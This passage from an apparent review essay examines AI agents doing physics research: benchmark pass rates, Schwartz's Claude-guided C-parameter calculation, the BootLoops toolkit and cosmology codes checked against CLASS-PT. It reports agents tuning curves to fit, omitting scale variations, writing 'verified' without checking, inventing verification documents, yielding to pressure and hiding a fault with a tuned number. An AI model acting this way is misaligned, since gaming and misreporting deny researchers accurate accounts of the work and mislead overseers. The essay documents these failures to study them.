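| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 45.8% | 27.4% |
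| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 7.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Time limits explain very little of the gap. Opus had ten hours per rollout but took about two and a half on average, and 95% of its rollouts ended within 5.4 hours. Astra took even less time.

Faulty grading is a more serious possibility, because Ansari and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the apparent failures on several older benchmarks. In FrontierPhysics, the reviewers concluded that nine of Astra's 168 rollouts should not have counted as failures. Eight failed because of badly designed tasks, such as one that required so large a grid that correct code crashed. In the ninth, text-recognition software dropped the minus sign from a correctly printed energy. Counting all nine as passes raises Astra's pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. Repairing the tasks, then rerunning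 or regrading the rollouts, gave 19.6%.

The results also depend somewhat on which model acts as the reviewer agent. When Opus regraded an early round of rollouts that had passed the numerical tests, it disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on five of Astra's 53 and nine of its own 67. In eight of those nine, Opus passed work that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. This more generous grading raised Opus's pass rate by only about four percentage points.

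As a further check, the reviewer agent graded the physicists' own papers and manuscripts. These averaged 96.2% on the quality criteria, which suggests that the agent recognises good work, but the average excludes the blocking criteria. Blocking criteria applied to the physicists' material in 19 tasks, and in three of these the material failed at least one criterion. In one of the three, on optical tweezers, the reviewers also judged that all three of Astra's attempts had failed because of the task's design. Some of the criteria are evidently too strict or too closely tied to the wording of the prompt.

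The all-or-nothing rule lowers the scores much more than grading errors do. In the early round, Astra averaged 83% on the quality criteria across all its rollouts, but only 15% of the rollouts passed. If a project had ten independent requirements and an agent met each one 88% of the time, it would meet all ten in only 28% of attempts. TheoPhysEval, by comparison, asked for only a few numbers per problem. A single wrong sign can invalidate a paper, so the rule has a basis, but a pass rate of 27% does not mean that 73% of the work was useless.

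Tacit expectations account for another part. Unlike TheoPhysEval, FrontierPhysics deliberately left things for the agent to work out. It often judges that an expert would have understood a requirement that Astra missed. But the people making that judgement had written the requirements themselves, and the Rydberg brief shows how hard it is to judge one's own wording. Giving the same briefs to physicists from outside the projects would show how much of the difficulty lies in the physics and how much in guessing what the author meant.

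That leaves open-endedness, meaning that the agent must choose a method and decide when a result is good enough. Sous writes that agents on a research project still drift, make inconsistent choices, forget what they have established and struggle to find the next useful step. For example, in a task on controlling superconducting qubits, Astra noticed that the last third of its results was noisy and published them anyway. A short problem gives an agent fewer chances to make such mistakes.

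Open-endedness cannot be the whole explanation. PRBench supplied both the question and the method, and the agents still failed, though they were older and had less time. Long calculations are difficult when the agent gets no sign that an intermediate result is wrong. FrontierPhysics is also only partly open-ended, because a physicist chose each question and already knew an acceptable answer. Scores could well be lower on projects where the agent must also choose the question.

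Strict standards, unstated expectations and weak self-checking together explain most of the gap better than a lack of knowledge does. The published results cannot show how much each contributes, because the two benchmarks differ in all three, as well as in subject matter.

Neither FrontierPhysics nor PRBench measures how much a supervisor would add, since no agent received feedback while it worked. The results suggest where feedback might help. Opus failed 122 rollouts, but its numbers were already right in 31 of them. If comments on a finished draft could repair all 31, its pass rate would rise from 27.4% to 45.8%. In the other 91, a supervisor would have to find an error in the calculation itself, preferably early. Researchers could test the effect of feedback by letting each task's author comment once on a draft and then grading the revision. However, an author who knows the answer would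 probably give better advice than a physicist working on a new problem.

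## A particle-theory calculation directed entirely by prompts

The agents in FrontierPhysics and PRBench worked without human guidance. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, instead guided Claude Opus 4.5, a predecessor of Opus 5.5, through a research calculation by typing instructions to it, and he ended up checking every step himself. The work produced both a preprint with a new formula in the theory of the strong nuclear force and an unusually frank list of the agent's errors.

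### The C-parameter and its shoulder

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they often produce a quark and an antiquark, which show up in the detector as two narrow sprays of particles called jets. If one of the quarks emits an energetic gluon, there is a third jet. The C-parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the overall shape. To calculate it, physicists build a 3 × 3 matrix from the momenta of all the particles. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ measure how the momentum is shared among three perpendicular axes, and they add up to 1. Then

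*C* = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁).

Two jets flying apart along one line give *C* = 0, and particles spread evenly in all directions give *C* = 1. The momenta of three particles always lie in a plane because they must sum to zero. One eigenvalue is then zero, the other two add up to 1, and *C* cannot exceed 3/4. It reaches 3/4 when the three particles have equal energies and move at 120° to each other. *C* can exceed 3/4 only if the event has at least four particles and their momenta do not all lie in one plane.

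The simplest calculation includes only three particles, so its predicted distribution ends at *C* = 3/4. There the curve drops abruptly from a finite height to zero. Near the symmetric arrangement, *C* ≈ 3/4 − (81/16)*r*², where *r* is the distance from that arrangement in suitable coordinates. The arrangements with a given *C* form a circle whose circumference shrinks in proportion to *r*. But *C* also changes more slowly as *r* shrinks, and the two effects cancel, so the height stays finite up to the endpoint. The distribution of thrust, the quantity that Badea and colleagues measured, has only a kink at the corresponding point.

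The next approximation allows a fourth particle and does something worse. If *c* = (8/3)(*C* − 3/4) is the distance above the step, the largest new term, relative to the height of the step, is

(*α*ₛ/2π)(2*C*_F + *C*_A) ln² *c* ≈ 0.106 ln² *c*.

Here *α*ₛ ≈ 0.118 is the strength of the strong force, and *C*_F = 4/3 and *C*_A = 3 are constants for quarks and gluons. The term is 2.3 at *c* = 0.01, 9.0 at *c* = 0.0001, and infinite at the step itself, which doesn't happen in nature. Further approximations bring higher powers of the same logarithm, so calculating one or two more approximations doesn't help.

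Resummation adds up the large terms from all the approximations at once. For example, at *x* = 5 the first three terms of the series 1 − *x* + *x*²/2 − *x*³/6 + … add up to 8.5, but the whole series adds up to e⁻⁵, or 0.007. In the crudest resummation of the C-parameter, 0.106 ln² *c* becomes 1 − exp(−0.106 ln² *c*), which is 0.90 at *c* = 0.01 and never exceeds 1. The spike disappears and the step becomes a smooth slope, which physicists call a Sudakov shoulder. The theorists Catani and Webber had already done this version. Schwartz wanted the next level of accuracy, which includes the smaller logarithms and the way *α*ₛ changes with energy.

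### A problem for a second-year student

Schwartz compares the project to one he would give a second-year graduate student, with an established method and a clear endpoint. He was confident that he could do it himself, so he would be able to check each step. He had also helped develop the method and, with two colleagues, had already applied it to thrust and a similar quantity called heavy jet mass (Schwartz 2026, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*). He therefore knew better than most supervisors would what the answer should look like.

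He first gave several leading models a single prompt asking for the whole paper, and all of them failed badly. He then tested whether any set of prompts could lead an agent to a good physics paper. He allowed himself only to type text prompts into Claude Code, and could not edit files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini, as long as those models had also worked from text prompts alone.

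Under the rules, he could not put his own algebra in the paper, but his expertise still entered through his prompts, at least one of which contained the decisive idea in a sentence.

### One hundred and two tasks

Schwartz asked Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for separate plans, then had all three merge the best ideas. Claude broke the merged outline into 102 tasks in seven stages. The stages ran from the kinematics of three particles, through the main formula and the resummation, to the write-up. The first two tasks were to review earlier papers.

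Claude wrote the result of each task to a separate file, wrote a summary of each stage, and read the earlier summaries before starting the next task. Schwartz found this very helpful because the model was much better at looking things up than at remembering them over a long session. Claude went through the seven stages in about two and a half hours. Schwartz had it postpone the numerical work because he expected to have to supervise that closely.

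Splitting the work into tasks also made omissions easy to see. Claude finished seven of the 14 tasks in the first stage and said it was ready for the second. Schwartz pointed out that half were missing. He also stopped it from merging two tasks and, after a crash, told it to do one task at a time and wait for him to read the summary.

By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked professional at first. It had also compiled EVENT2, an old program that simulates these collisions. Claude needed several attempts to get factors of two and histogram bins right, but its theoretical curves then agreed very well with the simulation. Schwartz then read the draft.

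### Plots that were too good

He found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch. Most of the errors were minor, and Claude corrected them when he pointed them out. After a couple more days, it could find no more errors, even when he asked repeatedly.

At this stage Schwartz had a plot with an uncertainty band that looked just as he had hoped. Theorists estimate this kind of uncertainty by varying energy scales that would not affect an exact answer. The more the curve moves, the more the missing terms probably matter. Schwartz had asked for variations of three scales, known as hard, jet and soft. Claude judged the hard variations too large and left them out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

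Schwartz caught this himself and decided he would have to check everything. Claude's failure to find more errors had been very little evidence that none remained. The plot's appearance would not have helped another reader catch the problem either, because the correct version in the finished paper looks similar to the faked one.

Claude's reports of its own checks were no more reliable. Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas expanded to the right low-order terms. It wrote several "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper, along with plausible reasons for them. When he challenged it, Claude agreed that this verified nothing. He found that it often wrote "verified" without checking, and that it stopped looking after it found one error. If he pressed it hard on a point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want.

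This last habit limits what a supervisor can learn by expressing doubt, since the agent may back down whether or not it was right. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, did not back down so easily in TheoPhysEval. Schwartz also added a rule to Claude's instruction file telling it to show each calculation or write "I don't know". He reports that such rules helped a little, but not enough.

Some of the other errors came to light in different ways:

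| Error | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Formulas in the draft differed from those in Claude's own task files | Claude found them when Schwartz told it to compare the draft with the files one by one |
| The draft asserted, without deriving it, that a low-energy gluon raises *C* in proportion to its energy | Schwartz thought the set-up looked wrong, and Claude found the mistake when he had it start again |
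| A program replaced the paper's formula with a simpler one from other examples | Schwartz spent hours debugging it |
| The draft repeated itself and presented guesses as derivations | Schwartz read it section by section |

Claude found errors in two of these four cases, but both times Schwartz had told it where to look.

### The wrong formula underneath

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which everything else in the paper rested. Close to the shoulder, the radiation involves three very different energies: *Q*, *Q*√*c* and *Qc*, where *Q* is the energy of the collision. At *Q* = 91 GeV and *c* = 0.01 they are 91, 9.1 and 0.91 GeV. Because they are so far apart, the calculation splits into factors that a theorist can work out separately:

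*R*(*c*) = *H* × (*J*₁ ⊗ *J*₂ ⊗ *J*₃ ⊗ *S*).

*H* describes the production of the three original particles, each *J* describes how one of them spreads into a jet, and *S* describes the low-energy gluons between the jets. The symbol ⊗ means summing over all the ways the jets and low-energy gluons can share an amount up to *c*. The final distribution depends on 1 − *R*.

Claude had copied part of this formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not notice the problem at once and then needed hours to be sure of it. He corrected Claude briefly, saying that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude derived the function, recalculated everything that depended on it, and got the calculation to work. Schwartz doubts that Claude could have found the error alone, because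 it had come to treat the formula as correct.

The preprint shows what was new about the function. For thrust and heavy jet mass, a jet's contribution depends on its mass, *m*. For the C-parameter at the shoulder, Schwartz gives the contribution as

*c* = 12 (*m*²/*Q*²) sin² *φ*,

where *φ* is the angle between the plane in which the jet splits and the plane of the event. A jet that splits within the event plane contributes nothing, however massive it is.

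This kind of mistake is quick to test for, because an event that lies entirely in a plane cannot have *C* above 3/4. Any formula in which a splitting within the plane pushes *C* over that limit must be wrong. The older jet functions, which depend only on mass, would fail this test. The unproven claim about low-energy gluons would also fail if it applied in every direction, because the gluons' contribution also depends on how far out of the plane they go.

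### Checks he had to name

Claude did not identify the tests a specialist would apply to such a calculation, so Schwartz named them one at a time. One test is renormalization-group invariance. Each factor in the formula depends on an arbitrary energy scale, *μ*, that the theorist introduces to organise the calculation. No measurable quantity can depend on *μ*, so the dependence must cancel when the factors are combined. Another is the fixed-order limit. If the resummed formula is expanded again, its first terms must match those of the ordinary calculation. In the preprint, the coefficient of the leading logarithm is 2*C*_F + *C*_A, as Catani and Webber had found, and EVENT2 provides a numerical comparison.

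Each check exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Schwartz estimates that a student who had never done such a check might need two weeks for it. Claude recognised what he meant from a brief description and needed about five minutes. Getting the results right took about a week, more than twice as long as Claude had spent on the first draft.

Schwartz also had Claude write out each calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, and asked GPT and Gemini to check it. The models caught errors in one another's work, and GPT solved the hardest integral, and Claude then used the solution. Schwartz treated agreement among all three as a good sign, but when he checked the calculations himself, he found a few places where all three had missed terms.

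One of these was a stray log(4π), which is about 2.5, large enough to matter. Integrals in this theory often come out infinite, so theorists calculate in 4 − 2*ε* dimensions, where the infinity appears as 1/*ε*, and then subtract it. The 1/*ε* comes with two constants, one of which is log(4π), and theorists usually subtract these too, a convention called MS-bar. None of the three models applied the convention correctly or could work out where the leftover log(4π) came from.

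Three companies trained these models separately, but the models presumably learned the subtraction from much the same textbooks and papers. Their agreement is therefore better evidence on a piece of algebra than on a convention. Schwartz did not count how often the models were wrong together, so his experience cannot provide a rate. Controlled experiments on critique are a better source for that.

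### The finished paper

The project took over 110 drafts, more than 40 hours of computing on Schwartz's own machine and 36 million tokens, about as many as Astra used on all 50 TheoPhysEval problems. The preprint credits Claude with all the calculations, the numerical analysis and the manuscript, but does not list it as an author because the preprint server does not allow this. Schwartz takes full responsibility for the content.

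The preprint, dated 7 January 2026, supports his description of the physics. It contains the new factorization formula, the new jet and soft functions, and the comparison with EVENT2. It also corrects a misprint in an earlier paper's exact formula for the three-particle distribution. The corrected formula gives the same step height as a direct calculation.

It still has a few slips that anyone can check by hand:

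- An early formula gives *C* as a sum over pairs of particles, with a factor of 3/2 in front. Counting each pair once, the factor should be 3. As printed, the formula gives 3/8 for the symmetric three-jet event. A later section uses the correct factor without comment.
- The text places the event in the *x*–*z* plane, but the momenta listed below it lie in the *y*–*z* plane.
- The derivation of the jets' contribution attributes it to the part of the splitting that lies in the event plane, and then concludes that only splitting out of the plane counts.

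The conclusion is correct despite three slips in the derivation. If the smallest eigenvalue is a small number *δ* and the other two are equal, the definition of *C* gives *C* ≈ 3/4 + 3*δ*/2. The contributions of the jets and the low-energy gluons follow in a few lines and agree with the formulas that the paper uses later. The slips are harmless, but they remained after a specialist's line-by-line reading. Two of them concern conventions, which Schwartz lists among the things that Claude handled badly.

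He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, Pattison's Harvard report on a panel discussion in April 2026, gives similar figures. Two weeks is between six and eleven times faster than working alone, but this comparison relies on one person's guess, since he never did the project without the model. The essay was also one of two pieces that launched Anthropic's science blog. The company had an obvious interest in a success story, although it published the failures in detail.

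### Moving the checks into programs

Supervising Opus 4.5 had been an ordeal, and over the summer of 2026 Schwartz decided to look for problems that suited the model better, especially those whose answers a computer could test thoroughly. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the resulting free toolkit for agents as a collection of programs for exact calculation that any capable model can run and extend under human supervision. Claude wrote most of the programs, including about a hundred for particle physics, and others are existing public codes or adaptations of them. Anthropic paid for the work but does not endorse the results.

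The division of labour differs from that in the C-parameter project. The model plans the calculation and decides which programs to run, and the programs produce every number and formula. Schwartz writes that "no result rests on the model's judgment".

The main application is to Feynman integrals. To predict how particles scatter, theorists draw diagrams of the possible processes, and each diagram stands for an integral. A computer can evaluate many of these integrals to hundreds of digits, but theorists prefer an exact formula. BootLoops looks for one roughly as follows:

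1. It works out from the diagram where the integral can become singular, which limits the functions that can appear in the answer.
2. It writes down the most general combination of those functions and uses symmetries and other constraints to reduce it to between 100 and 1,000 unknown coefficients. Sometimes the constraints alone settle the answer.
3. It evaluates the integral very precisely at a number of points and uses these values to fix the remaining coefficients.
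4. It searches for exact expressions for the constants, much as one might recognise 1.644934… as π²/6.

A formula with hundreds of adjustable coefficients can fit a great many numbers by accident. The acceptance test therefore uses new points *s*ₖ that played no part in the derivation. If *F* is the proposed formula and *I* a separate numerical evaluation of the integral, BootLoops requires

|*F*(*s*ₖ) − *I*(*s*ₖ)| / |*I*(*s*ₖ)| < 10⁻³⁰

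at every one of these points. The formula must pass at two levels of numerical precision and come with a program that evaluates it anywhere. An agent could make a plot look right by adjusting a curve, but it can't produce 30 correct digits at a new point that way.

Schwartz reports 30 integrals that meet this standard. Fifteen were already in the literature, and all agree with the published formulas, which the agent used only in the final comparison. He found no earlier calculation of the other 15. Some of these involve elliptic curves and more complicated geometrical objects, for which exact results are scarce. According to DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, Claude tended to stay with simpler integrals that lead only to logarithms, and Schwartz pushed it to try the elliptic ones.

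The test is very strong but not fully independent, because the same numerical method often supplies both the values that fix the coefficients and the values that test the formula. The second set does start from a separate simplification of the integral. Claude also rebuilt part of the program that carries out this method, and a bug there could affect both sets. However, corrupted numbers would be very unlikely to fit a formula with simple exact coefficients, and the agreement with 15 published results makes a general fault less likely still. A more likely error is that the agent sets up the wrong integral and then solves it correctly. BootLoops has a separate program that compares the integral with the diagram before the work begins. Schwartz also points out that agreement to 30 digits is not a proof.

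### When the programs refuse to answer

Other parts of the toolkit deal with rounding errors and incomplete searches. One of the examples is a sequence devised to defeat ordinary computer arithmetic:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/*x*ₙ + 3000/(*x*ₙ*x*ₙ₋₁), with *x*₀ = 2 and *x*₁ = −4.

The exact values approach 6, but a program that keeps 16 digits, or even 50, returns 100 for *x*₁₀₀ and gives no warning. BootLoops uses "ball arithmetic", in which each number carries a proven bound on its error. With 16 digits the bound becomes infinite, so none of the digits can be trusted. BootLoops then raises its precision until it can guarantee the digits requested. If it can't, it returns a refusal and reports which test failed. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had marked checks as "verified" that it had not made.

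When a program searches a finite set of possibilities, BootLoops looks for a mathematical identity that only the complete list can satisfy. A bug might still make the program skip some cases, so the user also plants artificial solutions and confirms that the search finds them.

None of these tools would have saved Schwartz much work on the C-parameter. The hard part was deciding which physical effects mattered near the shoulder and which jet function described them, and he had no 30-digit answer to check against. Supervision takes less effort in BootLoops mainly because its problems were chosen to have such an answer.

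### Thirty-six manuscripts

DeepTech reports that over three months Schwartz and 19 collaborators started with about 400 candidate problems and narrowed them to a set that yielded 36 manuscripts in 18 fields, including cosmology, ecology and linguistics. The work spans so many fields because the same mathematics turns up in all of them. For instance, biologists compare possible family trees of species using integrals that have the same form as Feynman integrals. BootLoops can calculate some of the biologists' integrals exactly, where biologists have relied on random sampling.

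Schwartz writes that a person set the targets and the standards, but does not say how much of each manuscript a person checked. Thirty-six manuscripts in three months is almost three a week, while correcting the C-parameter results alone took him about a week. Collaborators shared the work, the newer models make fewer mistakes, and much of the checking is automatic. Even so, it is hard to see how all 36 could have been checked as closely as the C-parameter results.

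Expert involvement also varied. Specialists co-authored the manuscripts on evolutionary trees and population genetics. Schwartz is the only author on those about clinical trials, Medicare's quality ratings, the American ozone standard and the undeciphered medieval Voynich manuscript, although he thanks advisers from several fields.

According to DeepTech, he could tell at a glance whether a breakthrough that Claude announced in physics was real, and often it was nonsense. He couldn't tell in other fields, so he began writing to specialists. Their replies were similar, saying that the technical work was sound but the result was not very interesting. Anthropic's summary of Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, describes the early results as "often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable".

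Claude solved an equation that nobody had managed to apply to large forests in about 20 years, and used it to test the theory that chance alone determines which tree species thrive. In a closely studied forest in Panama, the mix of species was changing 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows. In a typical response, the ecologist James O'Dwyer admired the calculation but expected the result to interest few ecologists, because most already knew that chance could not explain everything. He suggested subtracting the effect of chance and studying what was left. The geneticist Michael Desai also approved of the mathematics in another project and proposed a better question. DeepTech takes both reactions from Schwartz's own account, and both men became his collaborators, so neither reaction is an independent review.

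## A cosmology code checked against an existing program

An agent that rewrites an existing program can compare almost every function with the original, whereas Schwartz had no earlier result to compare with his new formula. Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, relied on such comparisons in the spring of 2026, when he had Claude Code build CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The work took 12 working days and 57 sessions. He then listed 15 problems that had come up and who solved each.

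### What CLAX-PT computes

Cosmologists describe the clustering of galaxies with a power spectrum, *P*(*k*), which gives the strength of the clustering at each wavenumber *k*, with larger *k* corresponding to shorter distances. Linear theory is accurate on the largest scales, where the ripples in density left by the early universe grow independently. On smaller scales the ripples affect one another, and one-loop perturbation theory adds the first correction for this.

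Sound waves in the early universe left wiggles in the power spectrum. Matter has moved since then, which shrinks the wiggles by a factor of roughly exp(−*k*²Σ²), where Σ reflects the typical distance moved.

Motion also distorts the map. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which depends partly on how fast the galaxy is moving towards or away from us. The apparent clustering therefore varies with *μ*, the cosine of the angle between a ripple's direction and the line of sight. The monopole is the average over all directions, and the quadrupole and hexadecapole describe how the clustering varies around that average. CLAX-PT calculates these three multipoles for matter and for galaxies, plus three spectra without the distortion.

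The reference program, CLASS-PT, is written in C and already calculates all nine spectra. CLAX-PT is also differentiable, meaning it can return the derivative of each output with respect to each input. It is written in JAX, a Python library that performs automatic differentiation by applying the chain rule to every elementary operation in a program. *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum* (Kobayashi and Akitsu, 2026) explains that a fit to survey data has to vary many parameters that describe how galaxies trace matter, and that ordinary random sampling works poorly with so many. Derivatives give the sampler a direction to move in. Estimating 30 derivatives by changing one parameter at a time takes at least 30 extra runs, while automatic differentiation can supply all 30 in a few times the computing time of one run.

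### Tests written before the code

Nguyen adapted his method from an Anthropic project in which agents wrote a C compiler. The oracle tests came first, so the agent had reference numbers from CLASS-PT before it wrote each function. Long output would have filled the model's context, so each test printed at most 10 lines if it passed and 20 if it failed, and wrote the details to a file. When a bug had several plausible causes, separate sessions investigated them in parallel.

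He also required the agent to test the code at several sets of cosmological parameters and barred it from using fudge factors. Even a 0.2% disagreement meant there was a bug to find.

The finished program compares with CLASS-PT as follows, for one standard set of parameters:

| Spectrum | Largest difference | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Three spectra without distortion | 0.31% | 0.04% |
| Monopole | 0.59% | 0.40% |
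| Quadrupole | 0.89% | 0.50% |
| Hexadecapole | 1.43% | 0.37% |

### Fifteen problems

| Who solved it | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, by repeating the tests | 10 | A matrix stored in the wrong order, badly spaced grid points, incomplete angular formulas |
| The agent, after the physicist noticed a number of the wrong size | 2 | An extra factor of *h*³, a wrongly scaled wavenumber |
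| The physicist | 3 | An unsuitable design, a tuned number, a missing dependence on angle |

Most of the ten were copying errors. The agent compared intermediate values with those from CLASS-PT until it found where they diverged, then corrected the line. One was a change to a test. The hexadecapole passes through zero, where percentage errors become very large, so the test now divides the error by the spectrum's largest value. The change is reasonable, but a supervisor should look closely whenever an agent changes the standard for its own work.

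The two problems in the middle row are easy to miss when comparing only the shapes of curves. Since *h*, a constant in cosmologists' units of distance, is about 0.67, a stray factor of *h*³ makes a curve about 3.3 times too low without changing its shape. A physicist who knows roughly how high the curve should be will notice the error. It is less clear who noticed which problem. Nguyen writes in his paper's text that he sped up the *h*³ correction, but in his table he credits it to the agent.

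### Thirty-three sessions on the wrong design

By session 24, the three undistorted spectra agreed with CLASS-PT to better than 1%, but the six multipoles were wrong by 8% to 86%. For the next 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, added angular terms and changed integration rules. Each change improved one multipole and made another worse.

The cause was how the agent chose to handle angles. The distortion multiplies the simplest spectrum of matter by (1 + *fμ*²)², where *f* is the rate at which structure grows. The average of this factor over all directions is 1 + 2*f*/3 + *f*²/5, which a programmer can work out once and store. The agent had built the whole program on stored angular results like this one, which are correct only if the blurring of the wiggles is the same in every direction.

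In fact, velocities along the line of sight add to the apparent displacement, so the blurring is stronger there. In the formula that Kobayashi and Akitsu also use, Σ² becomes

Σ²(*μ*) = [1 + *f*(2 + *f*)*μ*²]Σ² + *f*²*μ*²(*μ*² − 1)δΣ²,

where δΣ² is a second constant. Across the line of sight, *μ* = 0 and the result is Σ². Along it, *μ* = 1 and the result is (1 + *f*)²Σ², which is about three times as large for the redshift in these tests, where *f* ≈ 0.72. If 61% of a wiggle survives across the line of sight, only about 23% survives along it. The average over directions now depends on *k* as well, and no set of stored coefficients can be right at every scale.

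Nguyen first told the agent, without mentioning any physics, that its design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider. The agent defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients. He then told it that the damping depends on direction and proposed calculating the full spectrum at a set of fixed angles and combining the results numerically. The agent rebuilt the code in one session. The errors fell to 1–2%, and four of the six multipoles were immediately within 1%.

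The agent already had the information it needed. In its first sessions it had found two branches in CLASS-PT, one with the same damping in all directions and one with damping that depends on angle. It copied the simpler branch, which was sensible at the time, but did not reconsider when the tests kept failing. Nguyen did not try simply pointing it to the other branch, so the agent may have needed a physical idea or just a reminder.

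### The number 0.27

Two quadrupoles were still wrong by 1–2% near the wiggles. The agent traced the error to this formula:

*P*(*k*) = *P*_smooth(*k*) + exp(−*k*²Σ²)(1 + *k*²Σ²) *P*_wiggle(*k*).

The bracket prevents double counting, because the one-loop correction already contains the first part of the damping. If *x* = *k*²Σ² is small, e⁻ˣ(1 + *x*) ≈ 1 − *x*²/2, so the term proportional to *x* cancels. The agent scaled the correction in the bracket by a number *α*, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1% of CLASS-PT and passed every oracle test. Because the agent treated *α* as a parameter of an existing formula, it did not consider the tuned value a fudge factor.

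But the theory doesn't allow such a parameter, since any value other than 1 spoils the cancellation. The formula was wrong because it still used the same Σ² in every direction. A smaller *α* shrinks the wiggles, which presumably made up for some of the missing damping along the line of sight. The correct fix was to move the formula inside the new calculation over angles, which took three lines of code. If Nguyen measured the errors in the same way throughout, the wrong version matched CLASS-PT slightly better than the correct one, whose hexadecapole is off by up to 1.43%.

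The number stayed in use for 50 minutes. Nguyen gives two accounts of its discovery. In one, he asked what *α* corresponded to in the theory, and the agent replied that it corresponded to nothing. In the other, setting *α* to zero pushed the errors in the undistorted spectra above 1%, which suggested that it was masking a structural fault. Both may have happened. He also writes that tests at other cosmological parameters had been in use from the start but did not catch *α*, and he does not explain why. He counts rejecting the number and finding the correct formula as separate interventions.

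### How far one case can be trusted

Nguyen thinks the agent mistook reducing the symptom for fixing the problem. He also says that the oracle tests missed all three problems he solved, but this is strictly true only of *α*. The tests detected a fault, though not its cause. They failed throughout the 33 sessions, and they failed on the two quadrupoles until the agent tuned those quadrupoles.

The two situations need different safeguards. For a persistent failure, Nguyen suggests calling in a person after five to ten sessions without progress, which would have ended the search at about session 30. Catching a tuned number that passes requires a person or a routine to inspect code that appears to work. He proposes setting every new coefficient to a limiting value automatically and asking the agent where each one appears in the theory. The agent answered correctly about *α* once he asked.

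He claims more broadly that the design of the supervision mattered more than the ability of the model. The project cannot establish this, because he did not compare different models or ways of supervising. He also deliberately stepped in only when the agent was stuck. The count of 33 sessions therefore partly reflects how long he waited, and he had little chance to see his own advice turn out wrong. The log does not record who suggested each repair, so he relied on memory. A second pass through the log matched his account of who did what in 12 of the 15 cases.

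### CLAX, built with less supervision

CLAX-PT builds on CLAX, a differentiable Boltzmann solver. Boltzmann solvers calculate how photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter evolved together in the early universe, and predict the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 built CLAX over a few days. Mishra-Sharma knew the subject in outline but could not have written the program himself in any reasonable time.

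Mishra-Sharma spent most of his effort on the instructions. He asked for all the features of CLASS, the standard solver that CLASS-PT extends, and for agreement with it to 0.1%, which is roughly how closely CLASS agrees with CAMB, the main alternative. The agent wrote tests against CLASS and kept running them. A small error in one stage of the calculation shifts everything after it, so he recommends a single agent that traces faults through all the stages, with helpers when needed. He also describes a script that sends the agent back to work when it says it has finished. He checked on progress from his phone.

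CLAX agreed with CLASS to better than 1% on its main outputs but missed the 0.1% target, and in some regimes the agreement was not good enough for research. *DISCO-DJ I* (2023) had already presented a differentiable solver, written by specialists, that agrees with CLASS and CAMB to about 0.1%. But Mishra-Sharma points out that such projects took months or years and cover only some of CLASS's features.

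For a while, Claude tested CLAX at only one set of parameters. It also confused gauge conventions, which are different choices of coordinates for describing the same ripples, and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted immediately. Mishra-Sharma, an Anthropic employee writing on the company's site, did not publish a list of errors like Nguyen's, so readers cannot tell whether closer supervision would have brought CLAX to 0.1%, or whether CLAX contained a number like *α* that a non-specialist would have missed.

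### Approximations and bugs in the reference

Agreement with CLASS-PT shows that a new program reproduces CLASS-PT's results at the inputs tested, but those results are themselves approximate. In *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order*, Philcox (2026) compared CLASS-PT with a separate calculation that treats the damping more fully. The monopoles agreed to within 1%, but the quadrupoles and hexadecapoles differed by up to 4%. Most of the difference came from how CLASS-PT handles the damping. Without damping, the two calculations agreed to 0.2%.

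Fits to data usually absorb such differences into adjustable terms. But a program can match CLASS-PT to 1% and still differ from the full theory by more than that, and an agent that wrote a more accurate formula would fail the oracle tests. Kobayashi and Akitsu avoided this problem by also checking their program against slow, direct numerical integration and found errors of about 0.01%, though this tests only the numerical work, not the formulas.

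A reference program can also contain plain mistakes. *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends* (Bovy, 2026) describes how Claude extended galpy, a library for calculating the motions of stars that has been used in more than a thousand papers. Running the same calculations through new code exposed faults in the old code, which led to 40 sets of corrections. One fault made the spread of simulated stellar velocities about 0.7% too small, and an agent told only to match the old numbers would have copied it.

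Bovy also found tests that passed for the wrong reason. The new code was supposed to do the calculation in JAX or PyTorch, a similar library, but in places it silently called the old code, which produced the right answers. When he measured this, 220 tests, or about 5%, still relied on the old code in this way.

### Where the new code goes beyond the old

An old program that returns only values cannot directly confirm a new program's derivatives. The new program can return the right value but fail to track how that value depends on a parameter, and the derivative may then come out as zero. Bovy therefore compared 761 derivatives with finite differences, which he computed by changing an input slightly, running the code again and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. He required the result to converge as the change in the input shrank. Nine families of derivatives were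 wrong without raising an error, and some of those for a stream of stars were off by a factor of up to 45. CLAX-PT also had errors in its derivatives. Nguyen mentions that they were corrected after the 12 days, so they are not among his 15 problems.

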